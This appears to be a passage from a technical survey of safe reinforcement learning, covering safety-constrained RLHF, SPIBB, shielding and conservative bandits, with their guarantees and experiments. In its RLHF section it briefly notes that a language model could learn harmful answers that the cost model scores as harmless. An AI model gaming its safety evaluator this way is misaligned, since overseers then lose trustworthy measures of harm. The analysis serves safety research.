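*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. In ordinary training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the paper's method, people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and a reward model learns to score helpfulness while a cost model learns to score harm.

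The language model is the policy, and each prompt with its answer is an episode with one decision. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because training adjusts the model many times on the same prompts, the average cost will probably be lower on those prompts than on new ones. Chittepu and colleagues therefore add a safety margin, a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs, so training enforces a stricter limit than the real one.

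The trained model then answers prompts not used in this training. The cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the expected cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer may go back to an earlier model. The test needs no importance weights, because the developer can run the new model on stored prompts without showing anyone the answers.

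In their main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times at δ = 0.1, and none of the runs returned an unsafe model. Thirty runs without a failure are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. However, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the cautious training works but not that the test would reject an unsafe model.

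Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that imposes the cost limit during training but has no final test. Each method trained a model with 3 billion parameters once at each of five limits.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| Method of Chittepu and colleagues | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

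Greater caution didn't make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and judged the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. It judged the new method's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

With 4,000 prompts set aside for the test, as in the comparison of limits, the margin of the t-test at δ = 0.1 is only about 2% of the standard deviation of the costs. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern, and most of the remaining risk comes from the cost model. The guarantee applies to that model's scores, which are also used in training. If the language model learns to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, the test will count them as harmless too. An independent cost model, or people reading a sample of the answers, would be a better check.

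The limit also applies only to an average, and by the cost model's scores, between 1% and 3% of the answers were still harmful. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which is unlikely if people deliberately look for wordings that get harmful answers.

### Deploying, rejecting or abstaining

"No solution found" can mean that the candidate looks bad or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases for controllers of industrial plants. Its procedure takes a trained policy and returns one of three answers: deploy, don't deploy, or abstain. If it abstains, the plant runs on a conventional controller.

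The operator first describes the conditions the policy will face, such as sensor noise and delays, and how likely each is. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of these conditions. The procedure runs the policy in a simulator, concentrating on likely conditions near the point where the policy begins to fail. It needs about 150 runs, compared with 280 to 320 for two of the alternatives.

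A neural network then predicts the policy's failure rate from the results. To allow for errors, Jang and colleagues apply the network to 500 other policies that they have already classified as safe or unsafe using separate simulations. They calculate a margin from the cases where the network underestimated the risk. The procedure deploys the new policy if the predicted failure rate plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%. It abstains if the prediction is at most 5% but adding the margin takes it above 5%.

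With the settings used, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of deploying an unsafe policy. As with the definition of a safe algorithm, this doesn't by itself limit the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the procedure gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies, and 4.4% of those it deployed were unsafe. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to give definite answers equally often, the unsafe share was 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for the next-best method. Removing the option to abstain had the largest effect, raising the share to 16.4%.

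The guarantee requires that the new policy and the 500 others can be treated as random draws from the same pool. An engineer who trains 100 controllers and submits the one that looks best breaks this assumption, and the multiple comparisons problem returns. The operator's description of the conditions must also be accurate. When the actual conditions differed from the description by 30%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4%, although regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

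### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the data that a policy learns from instead of the policy. Their method is for tasks where nobody can write down a reliable cost function but people can say which of two short clips looks safer. A model trained on these comparisons scores whole trajectories for safety. The method keeps the highest-scoring trajectories, and a policy learns to imitate them.

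To decide how many trajectories to keep, Haroon and Fleming draw 200 at random and check whether each exceeded its cost budget. They first test the strictest selection, the top 15% of trajectories by score, to see whether more than a quarter of it is unsafe. If it passes, they test slightly larger selections one at a time, stopping at the first failure. They certify the last selection that passed.

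Each of up to twelve tests can use the full δ = 0.1. To certify a bad selection, the procedure must first wrongly pass the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This works only if the order is fixed in advance. On one navigation task, using the full δ for every test led to a certificate for 65% of random samples, compared with 30% when Haroon and Fleming divided δ among the tests.

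As with DEPLOY-RL, the guarantee limits the probability that the procedure issues a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the procedure issued certificates for only 25 of 6,000 random samples, and all 25 were wrong. The overall error rate was still only 0.4%, far below the permitted rate, δ, of 10%. On the navigation task with frequent certificates, only 7% of them were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting an estimate of how often the procedure would issue a certificate. Dividing δ by that rate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are wrong. For example, if δ is 10% and the procedure certifies half the time, at most 20% of its certificates can be wrong.

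The policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but the data qualified for a certificate on only four. A certificate is available before anyone trains or runs a policy, and other learning methods can use the same data. One of these methods exceeded the budget by nearly half on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data. After retraining on certified selections for the four tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs.

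Selecting mostly safe trajectories still doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. On another task, where the robot moves in a circle and the budget was 25, Haroon and Fleming repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Three of the policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6. Across all the tasks, neither the size of the selection nor its share of unsafe trajectories explained more than about a tenth of the variation in cost between seeds, which is far too little to identify the unsafe policies in advance.

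Haroon and Fleming tested each policy for safety by running it for 2,000 new episodes and computing an upper bound on its expected cost. An episode could cost as much as 1,000, so with 100 episodes the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound would have been about 71, which is more than the whole budget. With 2,000 episodes it was 3.5. The upper bound was within budget for all five seeds on ten of the 15 tasks.

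## How can a learner depart from the baseline only where it has enough data?

High Confidence Policy Improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Suppose a hospital has thousands of records of insulin doses at ordinary meals but only a handful from patients with a fever. A new policy might give better doses at ordinary meals and worse ones during a fever, but a test of its overall return can only accept or reject both changes together. The hospital would rather change the doses at ordinary meals and keep its current doses for patients with a fever.

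*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) raised this objection to earlier methods. It proposed building a model of the environment from the data and using it to decide in which states to depart from the baseline.

### Environments consistent with the data

The model comes from counting outcomes in the records. If they contain 200 high doses given at a certain blood sugar level, and the next reading was normal after 150 of them, the estimated probability of a normal reading is 0.75. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimated environment, M̂, in which a computer can calculate the expected return of any policy.

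The estimated probabilities of the next states will be somewhat wrong, so let e(s, a) be an upper limit on their total error for each state s and action a. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.70 for a normal reading and 0.30 for a high one, the estimates of 0.75 and 0.25 have a total error of 0.10. The more often a state-action pair occurs in the data, the smaller its e(s, a) can be.

Now let Ξ be the set of all environments that stay within these limits for every state and action. If the limits are wide enough, Ξ contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then looks for a policy π that is at most ζ worse than the baseline π₀ in all of them:

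J(π, M) ≥ J(π₀, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ,

where J(π, M) is the expected return of π in environment M. Whenever Ξ contains the true environment, π is at most ζ worse than the baseline there too.

This approach doesn't need a separate test set, because the limits hold for all states and actions at once and so cover whichever policy the search picks. The search can therefore use all the data, but the limits have to be wide to hold this broadly.

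This requirement is closely related to the older percentile criterion (Delage and Mannor, 2010). *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) applies that criterion to improvement over a baseline. The adapted criterion uses a probability distribution over environments, given the data. It selects the policy with the highest average return over that distribution, among those with at least a 1 − δ probability, under the same distribution, of being no more than ζ worse than the baseline.

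The probability here is over which environment the hospital is in, given its one dataset, whereas the definition of a safe algorithm fixes the environment and takes the probability over datasets. The percentile criterion is hard to compute, so algorithms use a set such as Ξ instead. If Ξ holds at least 1 − δ of the probability, any policy that passes in every environment in Ξ also satisfies the percentile constraint. The reverse isn't true, so using Ξ is more cautious.

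### Comparing two policies in the same environment

A robust decision process is a Markov decision process in which an adversary picks the environment from a set such as Ξ. Solving one means finding the policy with the highest worst-case return, and fast algorithms exist if the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. To check that the result improves on the baseline, the standard approach compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues show that this is too strict. Suppose Ξ contains two environments:

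| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| New policy | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The new policy is better than the baseline by 0.05 whichever environment is the true one. But the standard approach compares the new policy's worst case, 0.55, with the baseline's best case, 0.70, and so rejects the new policy. The baseline would fail the same test, because its own worst case is also below 0.70.

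Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within each environment and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

maximise over π the smallest value, over M in Ξ, of J(π, M) − J(π₀, M).

In the example, the new policy's guaranteed gain is 0.05. The baseline's own gain is always 0, so the best policy's guaranteed gain is never negative.

The best policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. In one example, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first environment and equals it in the second, and another does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in both environments.

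The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even finding the worst environment for a single given policy is NP-hard, because the same environment has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. If the hospital knew exactly what each of the baseline's actions leads to, the baseline's return would be a constant and the problem would become an ordinary robust decision process.

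Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm sets the error e(s, a) to zero for the baseline's actions. They argue that the data usually come from the baseline, so its actions have the most records. Laroche and colleagues object that a baseline with some randomness may take every action at least occasionally, in which case the algorithm sets every error to zero and treats the estimated environment as exact.

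### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues' own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), avoids the hard problem by restricting which policies the search may consider. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data, and build the estimated environment M̂.
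2. List the pairs that occur fewer than N times, where N is a threshold that the user sets.
3. For each listed pair, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action in that state.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

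In a worked example from the paper, a state has four actions, and two of them have too few records.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but the estimate rests on too little data, so SPIBB takes it exactly as often as the baseline does. SPIBB gives action 3 all of the 0.7 probability that the baseline splits between actions 2 and 3. The variant in the last column may take an action with too little data less often than the baseline, but not more often, so it can drop action 1, which looks bad. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that the variant is safe, though it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

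For the original version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy π is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N) ln(2SA·2^S / δ) ) − [J(π, M̂) − J(π₀, M̂)].

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor and V the largest possible absolute value of the return. The first term allows for errors in the estimated environment. The second is π's improvement over the baseline in the estimated environment, which offsets some of the possible loss. This improvement is never negative, because the policies searched include the baseline.

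The guarantee holds even though π still takes actions whose effects are poorly known. The proof treats each well-sampled action, together with any rare actions that follow it, as one long action. Since π takes the rare actions with the same probabilities as the baseline, we can estimate the outcomes of these long actions from the baseline's records. This is why the proof requires the baseline to have generated the data.

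### How much data the guarantee takes

Before SPIBB, the simplest way to get a guarantee was to require enough records of every pair. The number needed for each pair is

N = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2SA·2^S / δ).

In a small task with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, a user might accept a loss of ζ = 0.1 with δ = 0.05. The first factor is then 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. The dataset needs that many records for each of the 100 state-action pairs, or at least 820 million in total. If the baseline visits some state once per episode and takes a certain action there 1% of the time, collecting 8.2 million records of that pair takes about 820 million episodes.

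The number is so large mainly because small errors build up over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards matter for roughly 20 steps, and a wrong probability at each step affects everything after it. To keep the loss within 0.1, the total error in the probabilities for each pair can be at most 0.0025. With this much data, the resulting policy is within 0.1 of the best possible policy, although the user only asked for it to be within 0.1 of the baseline.

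SPIBB doesn't need every state-action pair to reach the threshold, but if the estimated improvement is zero, its threshold for the same ζ is four times as high, about 33 million records. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) point out in *More for Less* that the improvement isn't known until the algorithm has run, so a user who sets the threshold in advance has to assume it is zero. SPIBB follows the baseline on pairs with fewer records, so with any realistic dataset it would return the baseline.

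In practice, researchers choose a much lower threshold. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) ran SPIBB with a threshold of 10, which gave the best compromise between average return and safety in their trials. The table shows the theorem's guarantee at that threshold in the 25-state task, before subtracting the estimated improvement.

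| Threshold N | Permitted loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 181 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 328,000 | 1 |
| 33 million | 0.1 |

No policy in this task can be more than 1 worse than the baseline, and the estimated improvement can't exceed 1 either, so a permitted loss of 181 rules out nothing. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB is a sensible rule of thumb, and the evidence for its safety is experimental. A user who needs a guarantee could still test its policy for safety on held-out data.

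### The benchmark

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a task of this size, a grid of 25 squares. The agent walks from one corner to the opposite one, moving in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slipping sideways or backwards. The baseline's expected return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, used every method to train a policy on each dataset, and calculated each policy's return in the true environment. They repeated this 100,000 times.

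The reported results for each method are the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%. The second mean is a CVaR over datasets instead of episodes, so it shows how low the policy's expected return is when the data are misleading.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats the estimated environment as accurate, beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. If one of those examples turned out well, the algorithm built its policy around it. SPIBB can't do this because it needs at least N examples of an action before departing from the baseline. In the worst 1% of runs, the variant stayed above the baseline and the original did slightly worse. With N set to 20, both were safe and came close to the best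 possible return on large datasets.

The importance-sampling method, a version of High Confidence Policy Improvement, was nearly safe but improved less. Laroche and colleagues set δ to 0.9 for this method, a nominal confidence of only 10%, because that gave the best compromise between safety and average return. Their version also used the test data to compute bounds for several mixtures of the new policy and the baseline, then returned the mixture with the highest bound, whereas the original design tests a single candidate. The results show that SPIBB works better on small tasks with well-defined states, but they don't show how it compares with a method that tests a single candidate at 95% confidence.

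A second set of experiments used randomly generated environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, ordinary reinforcement learning was safe and performed better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" allowed for some loss, since Laroche and colleagues regard a policy as still good if it falls below the baseline by half the distance between the baseline and the optimum.

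SPIBB also did well when a random policy generated the data instead of the baseline, a case the theorem doesn't cover. It was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

SPIBB was also adapted to a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. Exact states almost never recur there, so the algorithm counts similar states instead and uses a neural network to estimate values. These approximate counts come with no guarantee. With datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, a standard deep learning method did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible return. SPIBB did better than the baseline on average and, with a threshold of 8 or more, in its worst 10% of runs too.

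In all these experiments, the researchers could test each threshold in the true environment. A hospital couldn't do this without trying the policies on patients, so it would have to guess a threshold or choose one in a simulator.

### Pessimism without a baseline

Many methods for learning from fixed data are pessimistic, meaning that they lower the estimated value of actions with few records. SPIBB is pessimistic in a broad sense, but most pessimistic methods don't take the baseline into account. They choose the policy whose lowered value is highest, and this alone doesn't guarantee that the policy will be as good as the baseline.

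The solution to a robust decision process has the highest worst-case return of any policy, so its true return is at least the baseline's worst-case return. Suppose the baseline's true return is 0.60, but its return ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 across the environments in Ξ. The robust policy is then guaranteed a return of at least 0.45, which is less than the baseline's 0.60. More data from the baseline would narrow this range, and with enough data the guarantee would approach 0.60.

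To get a guarantee against the baseline itself, the user has to add a test and keep the baseline if the new policy fails. In the grid experiments, robust policies failed this test on every dataset with fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so Laroche and colleagues also report results without it. Without the test, the robust policies performed worse than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had enough data to be confident of a return of zero, instead of going to the goal.

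Another method, the reward-adjusted decision process, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action, proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that action. In theory, the penalty in the grid task should have been about 100/√n, but the one that worked best was 0.003/√n, over 30,000 times smaller. At 0.004/√n the agent stopped approaching the goal, and at 0.002/√n it behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning. With the best setting, average return was excellent, but some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. The theory also requires a test against the baseline, which failed every time, so the version in the benchmark offered no guarantee.

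### Allowing small changes

SPIBB's threshold is all or nothing. An action with nine records must keep the baseline's probability, while one with ten can take all the probability available. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with a limit on the total risk of the changes in each state:

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε, summing over the actions a.

Suppose one action has an error limit of 0.2 and another, with far fewer records, has a limit of 2. Moving a probability p from the first to the second uses 2.2p of the allowance ε. If ε = 0.44, the new policy can move a probability of up to 0.2, whereas SPIBB might not allow any change.

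On random environments with a strong baseline, this method, Soft-SPIBB, had a higher return than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It had some room to improve on the baseline because Nadjahi and colleagues added a second, easier goal after creating the baseline. In the worst 0.1% of runs, Soft-SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories.

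The theoretical bound is again too loose to be useful at the settings used in the experiments. If the algorithm improves the policy only once, the loss is at most εV / (1 − γ). With the experiments' allowance of ε = 2 and returns of at most 1, this bound is 40. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require ε = 0.005.

### Getting more from the same data

The formulas contain the term 2^S because an action could lead to any of the S states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by breaking each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to four states, the first question is whether it leads to state 1. If not, the second is whether it leads to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so the probability of each answer is easier to estimate. Only the proof uses these questions, and the algorithm itself doesn't change.

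In the 25-state task, this lowers SPIBB's threshold for a loss of 0.1 from about 33 million to 18 million. The reduction is much larger in bigger tasks, because the threshold now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states and otherwise the same settings, the threshold falls from about 900 million to 28 million. The paper's tightest bound, which replaces the general inequality with an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, still permits a loss of about 73 at a threshold of 10, compared with 181 before.

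Knowledge of how the environment works can further reduce the data a learner needs. If a robot is equally likely to slip on every square of an icy floor, the learner can combine records from all the squares to estimate that probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools records using known similarities like this one. It also removes actions whose best outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. In several test environments, one or both of these techniques reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100.

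Pooling can also spread a mistake, since one wrong estimate then affects many states. In three of the five test environments, some runs did worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling. According to the paper, all the losses were within the permitted amount, but this is weak reassurance when that amount is about 2,895 in a taxi simulation. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 made the losses smaller and lowered the permitted loss from 41 to 19.

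*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) uses another kind of structure, in which a state consists of several variables and each depends on only a few of the others. The algorithm can learn these smaller relationships separately, which reduces the data needed by orders of magnitude. Simão also proves guarantees for cases where nobody has written down the baseline and the algorithm must estimate it from the data, as in the hospital, where the baseline consists of doctors' decisions. *Deep SPI* (2025) combines learned models of the environment with limits on each policy update.

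### Adding a shield

Copying the baseline is safe only if the baseline is safe. If doctors sometimes give a dangerous dose in rare situations, SPIBB will do the same. To address this, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield computed from the same data. The user specifies which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The method then calculates a range for each transition probability and bans any action that, in the worst case, is too likely to lead to an unsafe state even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

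The shield also applies to the baseline, so SPIBB falls back on a version of the baseline without the banned actions. Its improvement guarantee is then relative to this shielded baseline.

Shielding generally raised the return, especially on small datasets, across 1,000 runs in each of four environments with SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. In the largest environment, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher return than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

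The shield's guarantee also needs more data than SPIBB's thresholds suggest. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and δ = 0.1, three records of an action give an estimated probability a margin of ±1.27, which rules out almost nothing. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 takes about 480 records. In states where no action meets the safety limit, the method allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies. The limit also applies to each step separately, so with a limit of 20%, an agent could keep taking actions that each carry a small risk, and its total chance of reaching an unsafe state could rise well above 20%.

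## How can an agent explore without earning much less than its baseline?

An algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, such as SPIBB, has to keep copying the baseline wherever it has little data. An agent that chooses its own actions can collect the missing data, but some of the actions it tries will be worse than the baseline's. In most methods for limiting this loss, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes something to try, and the agent calculates the lowest total return it could have after trying it. If that total is below the required level, the agent runs the baseline instead.

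### Conservative UCB

In each round of a bandit problem, the agent takes one action, called an arm. Wu and colleagues started from the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB keeps a confidence interval for each arm's expected reward and plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. The upper end can be high because the arm is good or because the agent has rarely tried it, so UCB explores a lot early on.

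Conservative UCB adds a test. The baseline is a default arm with a known expected reward μ₀, and in round t the learner does the following:

1. Find the arm with the highest upper end, as UCB would.
2. Add up the lower ends for every play so far, counting μ₀ for each play of the default, and add the lower end of the proposed arm.
3. Subtract (1 − α)μ₀t, the total that the constraint demands after t rounds.
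4. Play the proposed arm if the result is zero or more. Otherwise play the default.

Step 3 gives a lower bound on the budget. Wu and colleagues make the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they are correct for all arms in all rounds at once. The constraint therefore holds throughout with at least that probability.

Suppose the default arm's expected reward is 0.5, α is 0.1, and the learner knows only that a new arm's expected reward is at least 0. Each play of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, and each play of the new arm could reduce it by as much as 0.45.

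| Round | Default plays so far | Tries so far | Guaranteed total if it tries the new arm | Required total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.05 | Default |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | New arm |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 4.50 | 4.95 | Default |
| 19 | 17 | 1 | 8.50 | 8.55 | Default |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | New arm |

As long as the lower confidence bound on the new arm's mean reward stays at zero, the learner can try that arm once every 1/α rounds, regardless of the default arm's mean reward.

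This can go on for a long time. Suppose the new arm is actually worth 0.6, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 0.05. With the simplest intervals that Wu and colleagues propose, and an observed average that stays at 0.6, the interval's lower end first rises above zero after 93 tries of the arm, in round 930. Exploration then speeds up, because the learner values all its past tries at the current lower end. It plays the default about 1,470 times in total, all within roughly the first 2,100 rounds.

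If the new arm is worthless, the learner tries it 144 times before its upper confidence bound drops below 0.5. Plain UCB would do all of these trials in a row, while Conservative UCB does one every ten rounds.

### The price of caution

Wu and colleagues compare their algorithm with a simpler one, BudgetFirst, which plays the default until it has saved enough to cover the most UCB could lose, and then runs UCB without restrictions. With K new arms and n rounds, UCB's worst-case regret grows roughly as √(Kn). Saving that much takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds, and the learner may lose reward in each round by not playing a better arm. In the example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20, so saving first multiplies the regret by about 20.

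Conservative UCB's regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of caution. The learner adds this price to its regret instead of multiplying by it. With 10 new arms and a million rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, BudgetFirst's regret is about 63,000 and Conservative UCB's is about 3,400, of which only 200 is due to caution.

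Wu and colleagues prove that any conservative learner's worst-case regret is at least on the order of K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

The extra regret from the constraint is often smaller in practice. Playing the default adds little regret when its mean reward is close to the best arm's, and the learner quickly rules out arms that are clearly bad. The learner doesn't need to know μ₀ in advance. It can estimate μ₀ during learning and use the upper end of the estimate to calculate how much reward the constraint requires, and its regret bound keeps the same order. Wu and colleagues simulated five arms, with a mean reward of 0.5 for the default and 0.6 for the best arm. Conservative UCB's average regret was eventually nearly as low as UCB's, and not knowing μ₀ made relatively little difference.

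These results assume that each arm's expected reward stays the same. Wu and colleagues also analyse rewards that an adversary may change from round to round. In that setting, the reward their algorithm gives up to satisfy the constraint grows as 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 in the example, instead of 1/(αμ₀), which is 20. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) protects the baseline differently. Its learner chooses combinations, such as the links that form a route through a network, and observes the delay on each link it uses. In each round it randomly follows either the baseline or a learning algorithm, with equal chances at first. When the learning algorithm's estimated losses are far enough below the baseline's, the learner doubles the learning algorithm's share. When the learning algorithm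 does too badly compared with the best fixed route, it restarts with a smaller share.

The expected shortfall from the baseline then grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, even against an adversary, whereas a 10% allowance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The expected regret against the best fixed route is still about √T after T rounds. But the guarantee holds only on average over runs, so a single run can do worse. The baseline must also use every link at least occasionally. Otherwise, the learner may have to give up almost all of the possible improvement to keep the shortfall this small.

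### Learning about many actions at once

A website that matches thousands of advertisements to millions of visitors can't estimate the reward of each combination separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the visitor's age and the type of advertisement. Only the weights are unknown, so the reward from one action also helps the agent estimate the rewards of others.

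The conservative linear UCB algorithm (CLUCB) keeps a set of weights consistent with the data. It proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It takes that action only if the constraint holds even under the weights in the set that give the lowest total reward for all its exploratory actions so far, including the proposed one.

The total reward that CLUCB loses by being cautious doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The learner's total uncertainty about its exploratory actions grows roughly as √t, but the shortfall that the constraint permits grows in proportion to t, so after a finite number of rounds the proposed action always passes the test. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline and averaging over 1,000 runs. CLUCB always met the constraint. The unconstrained version broke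 it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

### When the baseline's reward is uncertain

A learner that doesn't know the baseline's reward has to bound both that reward and the reward of the action it is considering, and it can easily count the same uncertainty twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates this with an action identical to the baseline's. Suppose the data put their common reward between 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 0.05, so the learner must earn at least 95% of the baseline's reward. Comparing the action's lowest possible reward with 95% of the baseline's highest gives 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.17. The test would subtract 0.17 from the budget even though the action can't be worse than the baseline. But whatever the common reward is, the action exceeds the requirement by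 5% of it, so it actually adds at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the budget.

Cheng therefore bounds the difference between the action and the baseline directly, using a single set of possible weights for both. Petrik and colleagues compare two policies within the same environment for the same reason.

Early uncertainty can also limit exploration after it has been resolved. If the learner deducts from its exploration budget for an unfamiliar action in round 3 and never revises the deduction, the budget stays smaller even after it has learned that the action was good. Cheng's second version recalculates the bound for the whole history with the current data and keeps the old bound if that is higher.

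Cheng tested these ideas in simulations with 32 candidate actions per round. Each run began with 20 past observations, followed by 200 rounds, with α and δ both set to 0.05. The table shows how often the learner had to use the baseline, averaged over 256 runs.

| Safety test | Past data on varied actions | Past data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
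| Bound on the difference, recalculated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

When the past data covered varied actions, the recalculated version earned 6.06% more than the baseline, almost as much as an unconstrained learner, which earned 6.13% more. Using separate bounds gave a gain of only 0.84%. Data on the baseline alone provide little information about other actions, and in that case bounding the difference hardly helped until Cheng added the recalculation, which brought the gain to 1.9%. The unconstrained learner gained 2.7% but broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs.

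None of the versions with a safety test broke the constraint in any of the 36 settings. But 256 runs without a violation can only show that the failure rate in one setting is below about 1.2%, so the main evidence for safety is Cheng's proof, which assumes that rewards are linear and don't drift. The savings are more impressive, because they come from better accounting without loosening the constraint.

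### When people only compare two options

The conservative learner of Deb and colleagues observes only which of two items a user prefers, not a reward. Its constraint applies to the score of the better item in each pair, where an item's score is its probability of beating the best available item.

CLUCB's test can fail badly here because it needs a lower bound on how appealing items are in absolute terms, while a comparison depends only on the difference in appeal between two items. Making every item more appealing by the same amount wouldn't change how the comparisons come out, so the bound may never become tight, however many comparisons the learner sees. Deb and colleagues show that the learner can then keep losing a constant amount per round, even if it knows exactly how appealing the baseline items are.

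The solution starts from the best item's score, which is always known to be 0.5 because the best item would beat an equally good item half the time. If the data show that a pair's average appeal is at most c below the best item's, the better item in the pair scores at least 0.5 − c/4.

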